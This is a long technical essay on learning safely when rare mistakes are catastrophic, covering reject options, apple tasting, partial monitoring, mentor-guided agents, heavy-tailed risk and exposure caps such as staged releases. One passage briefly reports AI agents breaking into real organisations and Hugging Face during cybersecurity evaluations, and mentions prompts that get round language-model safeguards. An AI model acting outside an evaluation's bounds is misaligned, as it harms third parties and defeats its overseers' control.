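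## The case for caution and asking for help

A fallback mode restrains a system only after an alarm. Supporters of caution want restraint in every decision, especially in how the system learns. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees improve by trying every available action and repeating the ones that work. This suits a program that chooses adverts, because a bad choice does little harm and later choices can make up for it, but a driverless car can't make up for a fatal crash. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Where some mistakes are permanent and feedback is sparse, they want the system to detect unfamiliar situations and ask a person for help.

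### The price of a question

The oldest version of this idea is the reject option, which Chow analysed in 1970. A classifier may decline to answer and pass the case to someone else. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and a question cost c. If the classifier's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Asking is cheaper whenever

1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c.

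With c at 0.2, the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of the threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

If the mistake is an accident that is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question, then c is 0.0001, and the system should act only if the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 comparable cases without harm to show this with 95% confidence. (A Bayesian who starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely needs only about 10,000, because the expected rate after n harmless cases is 1/(n + 2).) Asking a person in all 30,000 cases is as bad as three accidents. That is worthwhile for a junction that a fleet crosses a million times a year. There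 will never be 30,000 comparable cases of a horse on the motorway, so the system should keep asking about those.

Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed the probabilities were fully known, and that later researchers found the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. When the harm is this severe, even a small error matters. If a network's confidence is 99.99% but it is right only 99.9% of the time, the expected loss from acting is ten times the loss from asking.

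### Apple tasting

A learner must estimate these probabilities from feedback, and its own choices determine what feedback it receives. The simplest model of this problem is apple tasting, which Helmbold and colleagues introduced in 1992. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the toy problem behind the name, in which a learner in a packing plant looks at apples one at a time and decides whether to taste each one. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

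Suppose 70% of apples with spots are good. There is a 9% chance that the first two a learner tastes are both bad. If it then rejects all spotted apples, it will throw away good fruit indefinitely and never receive evidence of its mistake. The opposite error corrects itself, because a learner that wrongly expects an apple to be good will taste it and find out. Unwarranted caution can therefore become permanent. To avoid this, the learner must sometimes act against its current judgement, which is acceptable when the risk is tasting a bad apple but not when it is hitting a pedestrian.

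*Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a family of rules learnable under this kind of feedback if some algorithm's regret, the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with the best rule in the family, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study an easier version in which the learner chooses the order of the cases, which a car can't do with the hazards it meets. If one rule in the family is always right, the expected number of mistakes over n cases stays constant, grows at most logarithmically, grows roughly as √n or grows in proportion to n, depending on the family. If no rule is perfect, only the last two rates are possible. For a million cases, √n is 1,000.

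### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring generalizes apple tasting to cases where acting may not reveal the truth. According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), two functions define a partial monitoring game. For each combination of action and outcome, one gives the loss and the other gives the signal the learner sees. The learner has to infer the loss from the signal.

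Suppose a robot has to label sealed crates as glass or tins. Each wrong label adds 1 to its loss, and the robot is never told whether a label was right. It can also open a crate to see the contents, which adds c to its loss. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single action repeated throughout. Every finite game of this kind belongs to one of four classes, and varying c produces examples of all four. The last column ignores constant factors.

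| Version of the game | Class | Growth of regret over T crates | Regret at T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening is free | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Opening costs 0.2 | Easy | √T | 1,000 |
| Opening costs 0.8 | Hard | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Opening is impossible | Hopeless | T | 1,000,000 |

When opening a crate adds a loss of 0.2, it is the best action if between 20% and 80% of the crates contain glass, as in Chow's rule. The robot can therefore gather information through an action that is often worth taking anyway. If the loss from opening is 0.8, opening is never the best action, because labelling by coin toss loses only 0.5 on average, so the only reason to open a crate is to gather information. Opening k crates adds a loss proportional to k and lets the robot estimate the share of glass to within about 1/√k. That error can add a loss of up to T/√k over the remaining crates. The total loss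 is lowest when k is about T^(2/3).

In general, a game is globally observable if the learner can use signals to estimate the difference in loss between any two actions. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) explains that a game is locally observable if the learner can do this using only actions at least as good as the two being compared. Locally observable games are easy, and games that are only globally observable are hard. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) credits Bartók and colleagues with the four classes and their names. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof for the case in which an adversary chooses the outcomes.

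*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives two actions with the same feedback as an example of a hopeless game. Safety data can have the same problem, as with Dietterich's jumping pedestrian, whose near miss does not show up in the log. The developer then has to add another source of information, such as a better sensor or a person who reviews the video.

### Rewards that exist but stay unseen

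Partial monitoring treats each round separately, but a robot's actions change the situation it faces next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

Parisi and colleagues extended this model in 2024 to the monitored Markov decision process, which adds a second process called the monitor. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank symbol, ⊥. A hidden reward still counts towards the agent's performance, so ⊥ does not mean zero. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) suggests that rewards might become visible after the agent presses a button, for example, or while it works in an area fitted with instruments.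 The model suits tasks with sporadic feedback, such as that of a warehouse robot that may damage goods in any aisle but gets reports only for the aisles with cameras.

Trial and error can fail even when no mistake does much harm. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning they treat an untried action as very good until they have evidence otherwise. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it observes a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button to turn on monitoring, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes the coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one without pressing the button. It never observes that coin's value, so it makes the same choice every time. To learn that the large coin is better, it has to press the button, even though doing so looks like a waste.

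*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes the problem as hopeless if rewards are never visible. For cases where they are sometimes visible, Parisi and colleagues proposed that the agent learn a model of the reward and use it to estimate the rewards it cannot see. These estimates are only as good as unmonitored places are similar to monitored ones, and operators may have the fewest instruments where rare accidents happen.

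### Why trial and error can't find permanent mistakes safely

An agent in these models can still recover from a harmful experiment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" in which recovery is impossible. The agent has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent can't safely try either, and no algorithm does better than guessing.

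Every theorem about learning therefore needs some assumption that rules this problem out. The most common is that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone resets it at intervals. A less obvious version compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since all its actions are equally bad. Other researchers assume that the agent knows in advance which actions are dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with unforeseen events. The remaining option is to give the agent a mentor, usually a person, who can show it what to do.

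### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address hazards that designers cannot list. Their agent considers a large collection of world-models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to actions. It assigns a probability to each and updates these probabilities as it gains experience. It then makes each decision as follows:

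1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%.
2. It works out how much reward each possible plan would earn in the worst of these models, and selects the plan for which this amount is highest. The amount is the plan's pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much the mentor would earn.
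4. If that exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own plan.

Suppose three world-models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Plan A earns 1 in the first model and 0 in the second, while plan B earns 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. With β at 95%, the agent considers the first two models and prefers B, because B's worst result is 0.5 and A's is 0. With β at 85%, it considers only the first model and prefers A.

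The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. The collection includes a model that matches the real world exactly, except that all reward stops forever once E occurs. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish this model from the truth. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account, so any plan that leads to E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or, if every plan has a value of zero, asks the mentor. Let w_E be the probability that the agent initially gives this model. Then

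Pr(the agent itself ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β)/w_E.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to define E, or even to recognise it when it happens, so it is the closest thing in this literature to a formal guarantee against black swans that the agent itself causes. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can surpass the mentor, for example by learning to choose a reward of 1 over a reward of ½ more often than a mentor who decides by tossing a coin.

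This approach has serious drawbacks. If w_E is 1 in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be 0.9999999, and the agent must then prepare for some very unlikely worlds. It also avoids harmless new events along with disasters, because the proof applies equally to both. In an earlier experiment cited by Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The proof assumes that the true world is one of the models in the collection and that checking whether E has happened doesn't take too much computation. The calculations are intractable for any realistic collection. The results on performance and questions hold only in the limit, so an operator can't use them to predict whether the agent will stop asking after a week or a million years.

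### Avoiding catastrophe with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell wanted guarantees with definite rates. In their model, the agent receives an input in each of T rounds and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk in each of 30,000 decisions has only about a 5% chance of avoiding catastrophe, although each decision taken separately would be justified under Chow's rule.

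The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If x and x′ are two inputs, using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most

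L × ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant.

Even this assumption and a perfect mentor are not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the agent knows L and sees all the inputs in advance.

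An example shows why. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary divides this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and a coin toss has decided which. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, which is as steep as local generalisation allows when L is 1. Advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it has no advice for at least 9,000 sections. It therefore has to guess about 900,000 times and is wrong about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about

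exp(−450,000/40,000) = exp(−11.25),

or 1 in 77,000.

The positive result excludes such patchwork mentors by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the family can produce every combination of answers. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule of this form brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. With this measure, the inputs must also be random enough not to concentrate on a few points. That condition is unnecessary if the family is simple by a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.

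The algorithm combines two kinds of question. It asks at random from time to time and gives more weight to the policies that agree with the mentor's answers, which keeps mistakes few. Before acting, it also looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If that situation is too far away, it asks again. Any mistake it does make is therefore close to a case in which the same action was right, and local generalisation limits the harm. If n numbers describe each input, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

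regret ≤ T^(−1/(2n+1)),

number of questions ≤ T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

Both the total risk relative to the mentor and the rate of asking approach zero, but they do so slowly when n is large.

The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends the result to Markov decision processes with permanent consequences, where the agent also has to earn reward. It starts the agent and the mentor from the same point and judges each on the states its own choices lead to, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for behaving sensibly there. Plaut and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much as the mentor in this one. Earlier guarantees of this kind, by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, covered only a finite number of states, and their bounds grew in proportion to that number.

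In the new theorem, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question and the average reward lost per step both shrink as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows the resulting values if the constants are 1 and the logarithms are ignored.

| Numbers describing each situation (n) | Share of questions in a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
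| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image contains millions of numbers. The theorem gives upper limits on the number of questions, and a real system might need far fewer, particularly if it starts with a large set of recorded examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest this too, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, which was not obvious, but engineers can't use it to estimate how many questions a car would need.

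### When nobody can answer

A mentor may be too expensive, or unavailable when the agent needs one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain instead of asking for help. In each round, the agent either abstains or follows a policy that already works in familiar conditions. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1, but there is no limit to how much it can lose. The paper assumes that similar inputs have similar rewards, and it uses distance from a central point to represent how unfamiliar an input is.

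Two negative results show the need for caution and its limits. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that acts in the first round regardless of the input can have infinite expected regret. But if every input is far from the centre, no algorithm can safely learn which inputs it would be beneficial to act on, so the agent has to abstain forever.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm therefore acts only within a trusted region around the centre, whose radius is the natural logarithm of T, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward in each. It acts in a cube until the results show with high confidence that acting there does harm, then abstains there permanently. The algorithm's average regret per round goes to zero for any fixed distribution of inputs.

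This is still trial and error, though within a limited region, because the agent must get several bad results in a cube before it stops. That is tolerable if the worst outcome near the centre is a dented bumper. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, since enough later rounds can outweigh any loss. The model also requires that doing nothing be harmless, which is not true for an aircraft in flight.

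### How good are the mentor and the sense of distance?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as its mentor. They argue that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. This condition is hard to meet for rare events, since a safety driver may never have seen a horse on a motorway either. People have general knowledge that a narrow system lacks, such as that horses panic, but we can't infer from this how often their advice will be right.

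It is safer to let the mentor choose the action than to ask for approval of the agent's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same person would never take those actions. But the agent doesn't always have to obey. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that can buy an expert's answer and learn to correct it. Part of its bound on regret depends on the number of answers bought rather than the total number of rounds. To learn when an expert is wrong, however, a system needs cases in which somebody later established the truth, and rare events provide few of these.

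The theorems assume that the mentor responds before the agent has to act. A surgical robot can often pause for a minute, but a fast-moving car usually can't wait for a remote operator. One storm can also trigger requests from a whole fleet at once and overload the people who answer them.

Local generalisation is probably the weaker assumption. Plaut and colleagues defend it with the example of a spot on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres should carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one applies to the other. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 millimetres, the two spots would be far apart in a good description of the image. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it must be able to measure the distance it implies between a new case and the nearest earlier one. Plaut and colleagues show that without some such assumption, avoiding catastrophe is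 impossible even for simple families of policies.

In practice this requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge. The agent will ask about an object that is far from everything in its experience, even if nobody foresaw it. But existing detectors often classify new inputs as familiar when they resemble known ones. An agent that relied on such a detector might mistake a rare road sign for a common one, follow the advice it was given for the common sign and never ask for help.

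## The case for limiting exposure

A cautious system that mistakes a rare road sign for a common one will act without asking for help. Supporters of limiting exposure expect some surprises to get past every model, detector and test this way, so they try to limit the harm a surprise could do, whatever its probability. A 20-kilogram delivery robot moving at walking pace may encounter a horse, a marching band or something nobody has thought of. It is unlikely to kill anyone in any of these encounters, so its maker doesn't need to know how often they happen.

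### Probabilities that data can't supply

The argument for limiting exposure comes mainly from finance. Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, wrote during the banking crisis that no known statistical method can estimate the probability of a rare, very large event from past data with acceptable accuracy. People can't observe the probability distribution that produced the data, and the many distributions that fit the data can give very different probabilities for events larger than any recorded. Estimates therefore depend more on theory as events become rarer.

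Taleb reckons that if something happens once every 1,000 days, estimating its frequency takes about 3,000 days of data. For an event that happens once every 5,000 days, it takes at least 15,000 days (41 years), and conditions would have to stay the same throughout. The record would still contain only about three such events. Collecting the hundred or so needed for a relative error of 10% would take nearly 1,400 years.

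A bad estimate does little harm if nothing important depends on it. Taleb sorts decisions by whether the size of an event matters or only its occurrence, and by whether one event can dominate the total. For example, adding the heaviest person in the world to a group of 1,000 barely changes the group's total weight, but adding Bill Gates greatly increases its total wealth. Decisions in which size matters and one event can dominate fall in what Taleb calls the "fourth quadrant". For these, he advises against relying on statistics and recommends changing the exposure so that a large event can no longer do much damage, which he calls "clipping tails".

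Some rare events do have knowable probabilities. Insurers price the risk of fatal crashes, and engineers can calculate how often two independent pumps will fail together if they know how often each fails alone. Taleb's claim is about losses with heavy tails, where extremely large losses are rare but not negligible. He treats anything whose probabilities he doesn't know as if it had heavy tails, but he presents this as a rule for making decisions, so it isn't evidence that unforeseen events have them.

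### How a sample can miss most of the loss

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of a heavy tail. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

Pr(X > x) = x^(−α),

where α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. If α is above 1, the average loss is α/(α − 1), and the largest fraction q of losses makes up

q^(1 − 1/α)

of the total. With α at 1.1, the average loss is 11, and the top 1% of losses make up 0.01^0.0909, or about 66%, of the total. The largest one in a million make up 28%.

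A developer who has recorded 100 losses has a 37% chance of having seen none from the top 1%. The average of such a sample would be about 3.8 instead of 11, and the developer could not tell from the sample that the average was too low.

According to *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014), the top percentile's share of the total is on average lower in a sample than its true value, and for very heavy tails this bias remains significant even in very large samples. The measured share can rise as the sample grows, according to *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), and this can be mistaken for a real change. Combining two groups also tends to give a higher share than the average of their separate shares. Two car companies that analyse their accident logs separately may therefore both underestimate how much of the harm comes from the worst events.

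The tail index, α, is hard to estimate. With 100 losses and α at 1.1, the standard error is about α/√100, or 0.11, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.9 to 1.3. The table shows how this uncertainty affects the average loss, with and without a cap of 66 on any single loss. If α is 1.1, about 1% of losses would exceed 66 without the cap.

| Tail index α | Average loss without a cap | Average loss with a cap at 66 |
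|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 1.0 | Infinite | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | Infinite | 6.2 |

With the cap, the average loss less than doubles across this range of α, so a developer who can enforce the cap can plan reasonably well even with a poor estimate of α. Without a cap, a developer with the same estimate can't tell whether the average loss is 4.3 or infinite.

The harm from a single car crash has a lighter tail, because a car holds only a few people and usually hits only a few more. But a fault that affects every car running the same software could do far more damage at once.

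### Extreme events that give warning

Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, disputes the idea that extreme events can't be predicted. He argues that some of the largest events, which he calls "dragon-kings", belong to a separate population with causes of their own. Smaller events of the same type follow a power law such as the Pareto distribution, but dragon-kings do not fit it. They often occur near a tipping point, where gradual change suddenly puts a system into a different state. *Prediction* (2010) uses earthquakes to illustrate the view Sornette opposes: if a great earthquake is just a small one that didn't stop growing, nothing distinguishes it from the others in advance.

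Sornette presents examples from six fields, including financial crashes, epileptic seizures and the sounds that materials emit as they fail. He forecasts by looking for a trend that accelerates towards a critical moment, with oscillations that speed up as it approaches. He discusses using this method to predict when materials will break and financial bubbles will end.

If such warnings are reliable, an operator can reduce exposure temporarily instead of permanently. This could work for a cracking bridge or a battery that is slowly overheating, but a car has no build-up to measure before a horse jumps a fence in front of it. A forecasting method also needs a low rate of false alarms, which a few successful predictions can't establish. Sornette's examples are a good reason to look for precursors, but an operator still needs a cap on exposure for events that have none.

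### Surprises in a world that hasn't changed

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can occur even in an unchanging environment, because people misjudge how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Developers often attribute black swans to changes in the environment. One of the paper's examples is the death of Victor Prather, who took part in a 1961 balloon flight to 113,720 feet to test a space suit. After a successful test, he came down at sea and opened his faceplate for fresh air. He then slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and his suit filled up. Lee and colleagues say the planners had underestimated the risk of an open faceplate because it seemed a minor detail.

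Lee and colleagues compare two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions. The true process has the real world's probabilities and rewards. In the perceived process, a function w distorts the probabilities and a function u distorts the rewards. An event is a black swan if people perceive its small but positive probability as zero and underestimate the loss by more than a set amount C.

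In the simplest cases, misjudgement doesn't lead to a worse choice. With only one step, each action has a fixed reward, and the function u keeps rewards in the same order, so the action that looks best is the best. With several steps but only two states, the person should choose the action most likely to lead to the better state, and the function w keeps the probabilities in the same order.

The proof for two states assumes that all reward comes at the last step, and the result can fail without this assumption. For example, a car might be either intact or wrecked. Checking the brakes reduces the reward by 1, and skipping the check brings a 1% chance of a wreck that reduces it by 1,000. Someone who perceives that chance as zero will skip the check, saving 1 but losing 10 on average.

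With three states, distorted probabilities can change the choice even if all reward comes at the end and people value every outcome correctly. Suppose a car can arrive on time, arrive late or crash, with losses of 0, 15 and 100,000. It always arrives late on the slow road. On the fast road, it crashes on one trip in 1,000 and otherwise arrives on time. The expected loss is 15 for the slow road and 100 for the fast one. A planner who rounds one in 1,000 down to zero will choose the fast road and lose an extra 85 per trip on average.

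Lee and colleagues prove that such a case exists for three states and two steps. They conclude that the discrepancy increases with the number of states and steps, but this doesn't follow from one case.

They also give a lower bound on the difference between the true value of a policy and its perceived value. It holds under certain conditions on the quantities involved, and apart from a constant factor it is

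[(R_max − R_bs) × ε_min − R_bs × ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max².

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, and R_bs is the size above which people underestimate a loss by more than C. The probability of a black swan lies between ε_min and ε_bs. The bound doesn't shrink as an agent collects more data, because the data already contain the misjudgement. For example, if a log records near misses as uneventful trips, a longer log only makes the developer more confident in the wrong value.

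The bound is useful only if the expression in square brackets is positive. Since ε_min can't exceed ε_bs, this requires R_bs to be less than half of R_max, so people must seriously underestimate losses over more than half of the possible range. The bound also concerns how people value a policy, not whether they choose the right one. Someone who misvalues every option may still pick the best one, as in the one-step case.

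The psychological evidence is mixed on whether people overrate or underrate rare risks. Lee and colleagues base their distortions on cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. In their insurance example, most people pay 15 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of only 10. These people give a rare loss too much weight, whereas a rare loss is a black swan only if people ignore it. Lee and colleagues also mention workers in dangerous jobs who underestimate the risk because they have never seen an accident. People probably overrate a rare hazard when someone has drawn their attention to it and overlook it otherwise.

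Lee and colleagues want future algorithms to correct such misperceptions. Capping losses is cruder, but it works even if nobody discovers the mistake.

### Antifragile safety

A cap on exposure limits the damage from a surprise but doesn't make the next one less likely. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should become safer with each surprise. They call this "antifragile" safety, after Taleb's word for things that benefit from shocks rather than only withstanding them, as a robust system does, or recovering from them, as a resilient one does.

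Jin and Lee recommend regular stress tests in simulators and isolated test environments, run by outside testers as well as the developer's own staff. Logs of near misses should be turned into new simulated scenarios, and newly discovered faults should be listed in a public database, like the existing one for software vulnerabilities. Where feedback is partial or sporadic, they recommend anomaly detection, fallback modes and expanded simulation.

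To measure progress, Jin and Lee define a robustness gap Δ(t), the true value of the best policy minus that of the policy developers consider best after their t-th update. A system is antifragile if the average gap over all updates keeps falling, and fragile if it keeps rising. In the two-road example, the gap is 85, and it drops to zero once the planner accounts for the chance of a crash. But calculating the gap requires the true probabilities. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model people can build instead, but that model also leaves out anything nobody has thought of.

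They also claim that black swans are inevitable in complex systems. Their Theorem 3.3 states that for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken view in which the best-looking policy is catastrophic in reality. Taken literally, this is too strong, since no mistake can cause a catastrophe in an environment where every outcome is harmless. Even where catastrophes are possible, the theorem shows only that a disastrous misjudgement could exist, not that any particular developer has made one.

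A corollary gives a lower bound on the gap. Let c be the least by which people misvalue their chosen policy, and ε the most by which they misvalue the best one. If the chosen policy looks better than the best one by at most δ, then

Δ ≥ c − δ − ε.

For the two roads, c is 100, δ is 15 and ε is 0, which again gives 85. The arithmetic is correct, but it takes a large misjudgement c as given, when the argument for inevitability had to establish it.

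The historical evidence is more convincing. Jin and Lee point out that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack neural networks that the field had considered unlikely or impractical. Users also keep finding prompts that get around the safeguards of language models. This history makes more surprises very likely wherever people are actively looking for weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about a robot in a closed warehouse.

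Jin and Lee anticipate the objection that safety requires caution, not experimentation. They reply that they would keep existing safeguards and use stress selectively within them, in simulations or small trials where the system can recover from a failure. This is reasonable when engineers know which failures are recoverable, but they can't be sure of that for unforeseen failures. A controlled test can also affect systems outside it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another evaluation.

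### Ways to cap the loss

Operators can limit exposure by narrowing the operating conditions, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy by three-quarters, regardless of the hazard. Such limits are more reliable if a separate mechanism enforces them. A speed governor still works when the driving software interprets the road incorrectly, but a limit inside that software may fail too.

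In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few units or users and extends it to the rest only if it performs well. When real-world testing is unavoidable, Jin and Lee recommend starting with a small group or with uses that are not critical. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, a new version has a fault that causes an incident every 10,000 miles, and engineers need two days after the first incident to withdraw it. Releasing the version to every car at once would lead to about 200 incidents, compared with about three if only 1% of the cars received it.

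This works much less well for rare faults. Two weeks on 1% of the fleet amount to 140,000 miles. A fault that causes an incident once in 100 million miles has only about a 0.14% chance of causing one in that distance, so the developer will almost certainly miss it and release the software to the whole fleet.

Capping the number of units that share one software version can reduce the harm from a fault. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 cars and every version has the same small chance of a fault that stops all its cars at once. Dividing the fleet equally among five versions doesn't change the expected number of stopped cars, but a single fault now stops 2,000 cars instead of 10,000. This matters if harm grows faster than the number of stopped cars, for example because they block ambulances. If harm grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, the expected harm falls by four-fifths.

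This works only if the versions don't share blind spots, the way the networks in an ensemble may. Each version also covers only a fifth of the miles, so a failure-free record gives an upper bound on its failure rate five times as high as if one version had covered them all.

Reversible actions limit harm because people can undo them after finding a mistake. A software agent can move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or edit a copy of a database until a person approves the changes. The time allowed for undoing an action must be longer than the time between checks. If someone reviews the agent's work once a week and the recycle bin empties every night, most wrongly deleted files will be gone before the review.

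AI developers limited exposure in several of these ways in 2026, often after an incident. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Also in August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety framework, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI acted without proof of danger, which fits Taleb's view that people need evidence of safety before taking a large risk. OpenAI released Astra in September, first to a limited set of organisations, and restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

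### The cost in service and learning

Restrictions also take away useful services. Suppose driverless cars could cover a billion miles a year with half the death rate of human drivers. At the 2024 US rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 people would die if humans drove those miles, instead of 6. Keeping the driverless cars off the road for a year would therefore lead to about six more deaths. That is worthwhile only if it prevents more than six deaths on average from surprises that the lower death rate doesn't account for. Limiting exposure reduces a regulator's need for probabilities, but the regulator still needs at least a rough idea of how likely such surprises are to decide whether a restriction is worthwhile.

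Lee and colleagues raise a similar problem with planning for the worst case, which they say becomes far too conservative once it includes black swans. Someone who planned this way might never deposit money in a bank, because any bank can fail. A cap on the amount held in any one bank is less extreme, since the saver could divide the money among several.

Limits also slow learning, because a smaller fleet takes longer to build a safety record. As in apple tasting, an unnecessary restriction can become permanent, since cars that never use freeways provide no evidence of how well they would drive there. A developer can relax a limit in small steps, or run the software in cars that people drive and record what it would have done, although the recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to those actions.

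## Do simulated and extrapolated events match real ones?

A developer who wants to relax a limit needs a rough estimate of how often the system will fail without it. The road record is too short to provide this for rare failures, so the estimate has to come from a simulator or from extrapolation. Either can produce a precise number that is badly wrong, and researchers can seldom check it against real failure rates.

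### When the model of disturbances is wrong

Importance sampling, which makes failures common in simulation and then corrects for it, takes the probabilities of everyday disturbances as given. In the earlier example, the error in a measured distance follows a standard normal distribution and the car crashes whenever the error exceeds 4.75, about once in a million drives. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1. The true crash rate is then

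Pr(Z > 4.75/1.2) = Pr(Z > 3.96) ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁵,

which is about 37 times higher. With a true standard deviation of 1.1 it is about 8 times higher, and with 0.8 it is about 700 times lower. The developer's 540 runs still give a standard error of 10% in every case, because the standard error measures only the noise from drawing disturbances at random.

This mistake is avoidable, since about 5,000 ordinary readings are enough to measure a sensor's standard deviation to within 1%. The shape of the tail is much harder to measure. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is a stray reflection, with a standard deviation of 3, and the rest behave as assumed. The overall standard deviation rises only to 1.004, but the crash rate rises about 57-fold. A sample of 5,000 readings would contain about five reflections, and typically one or two of them would be above 3 or below −3. About 13 ordinary readings would also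 be outside that range, so the developer would have little reason to suspect a problem.

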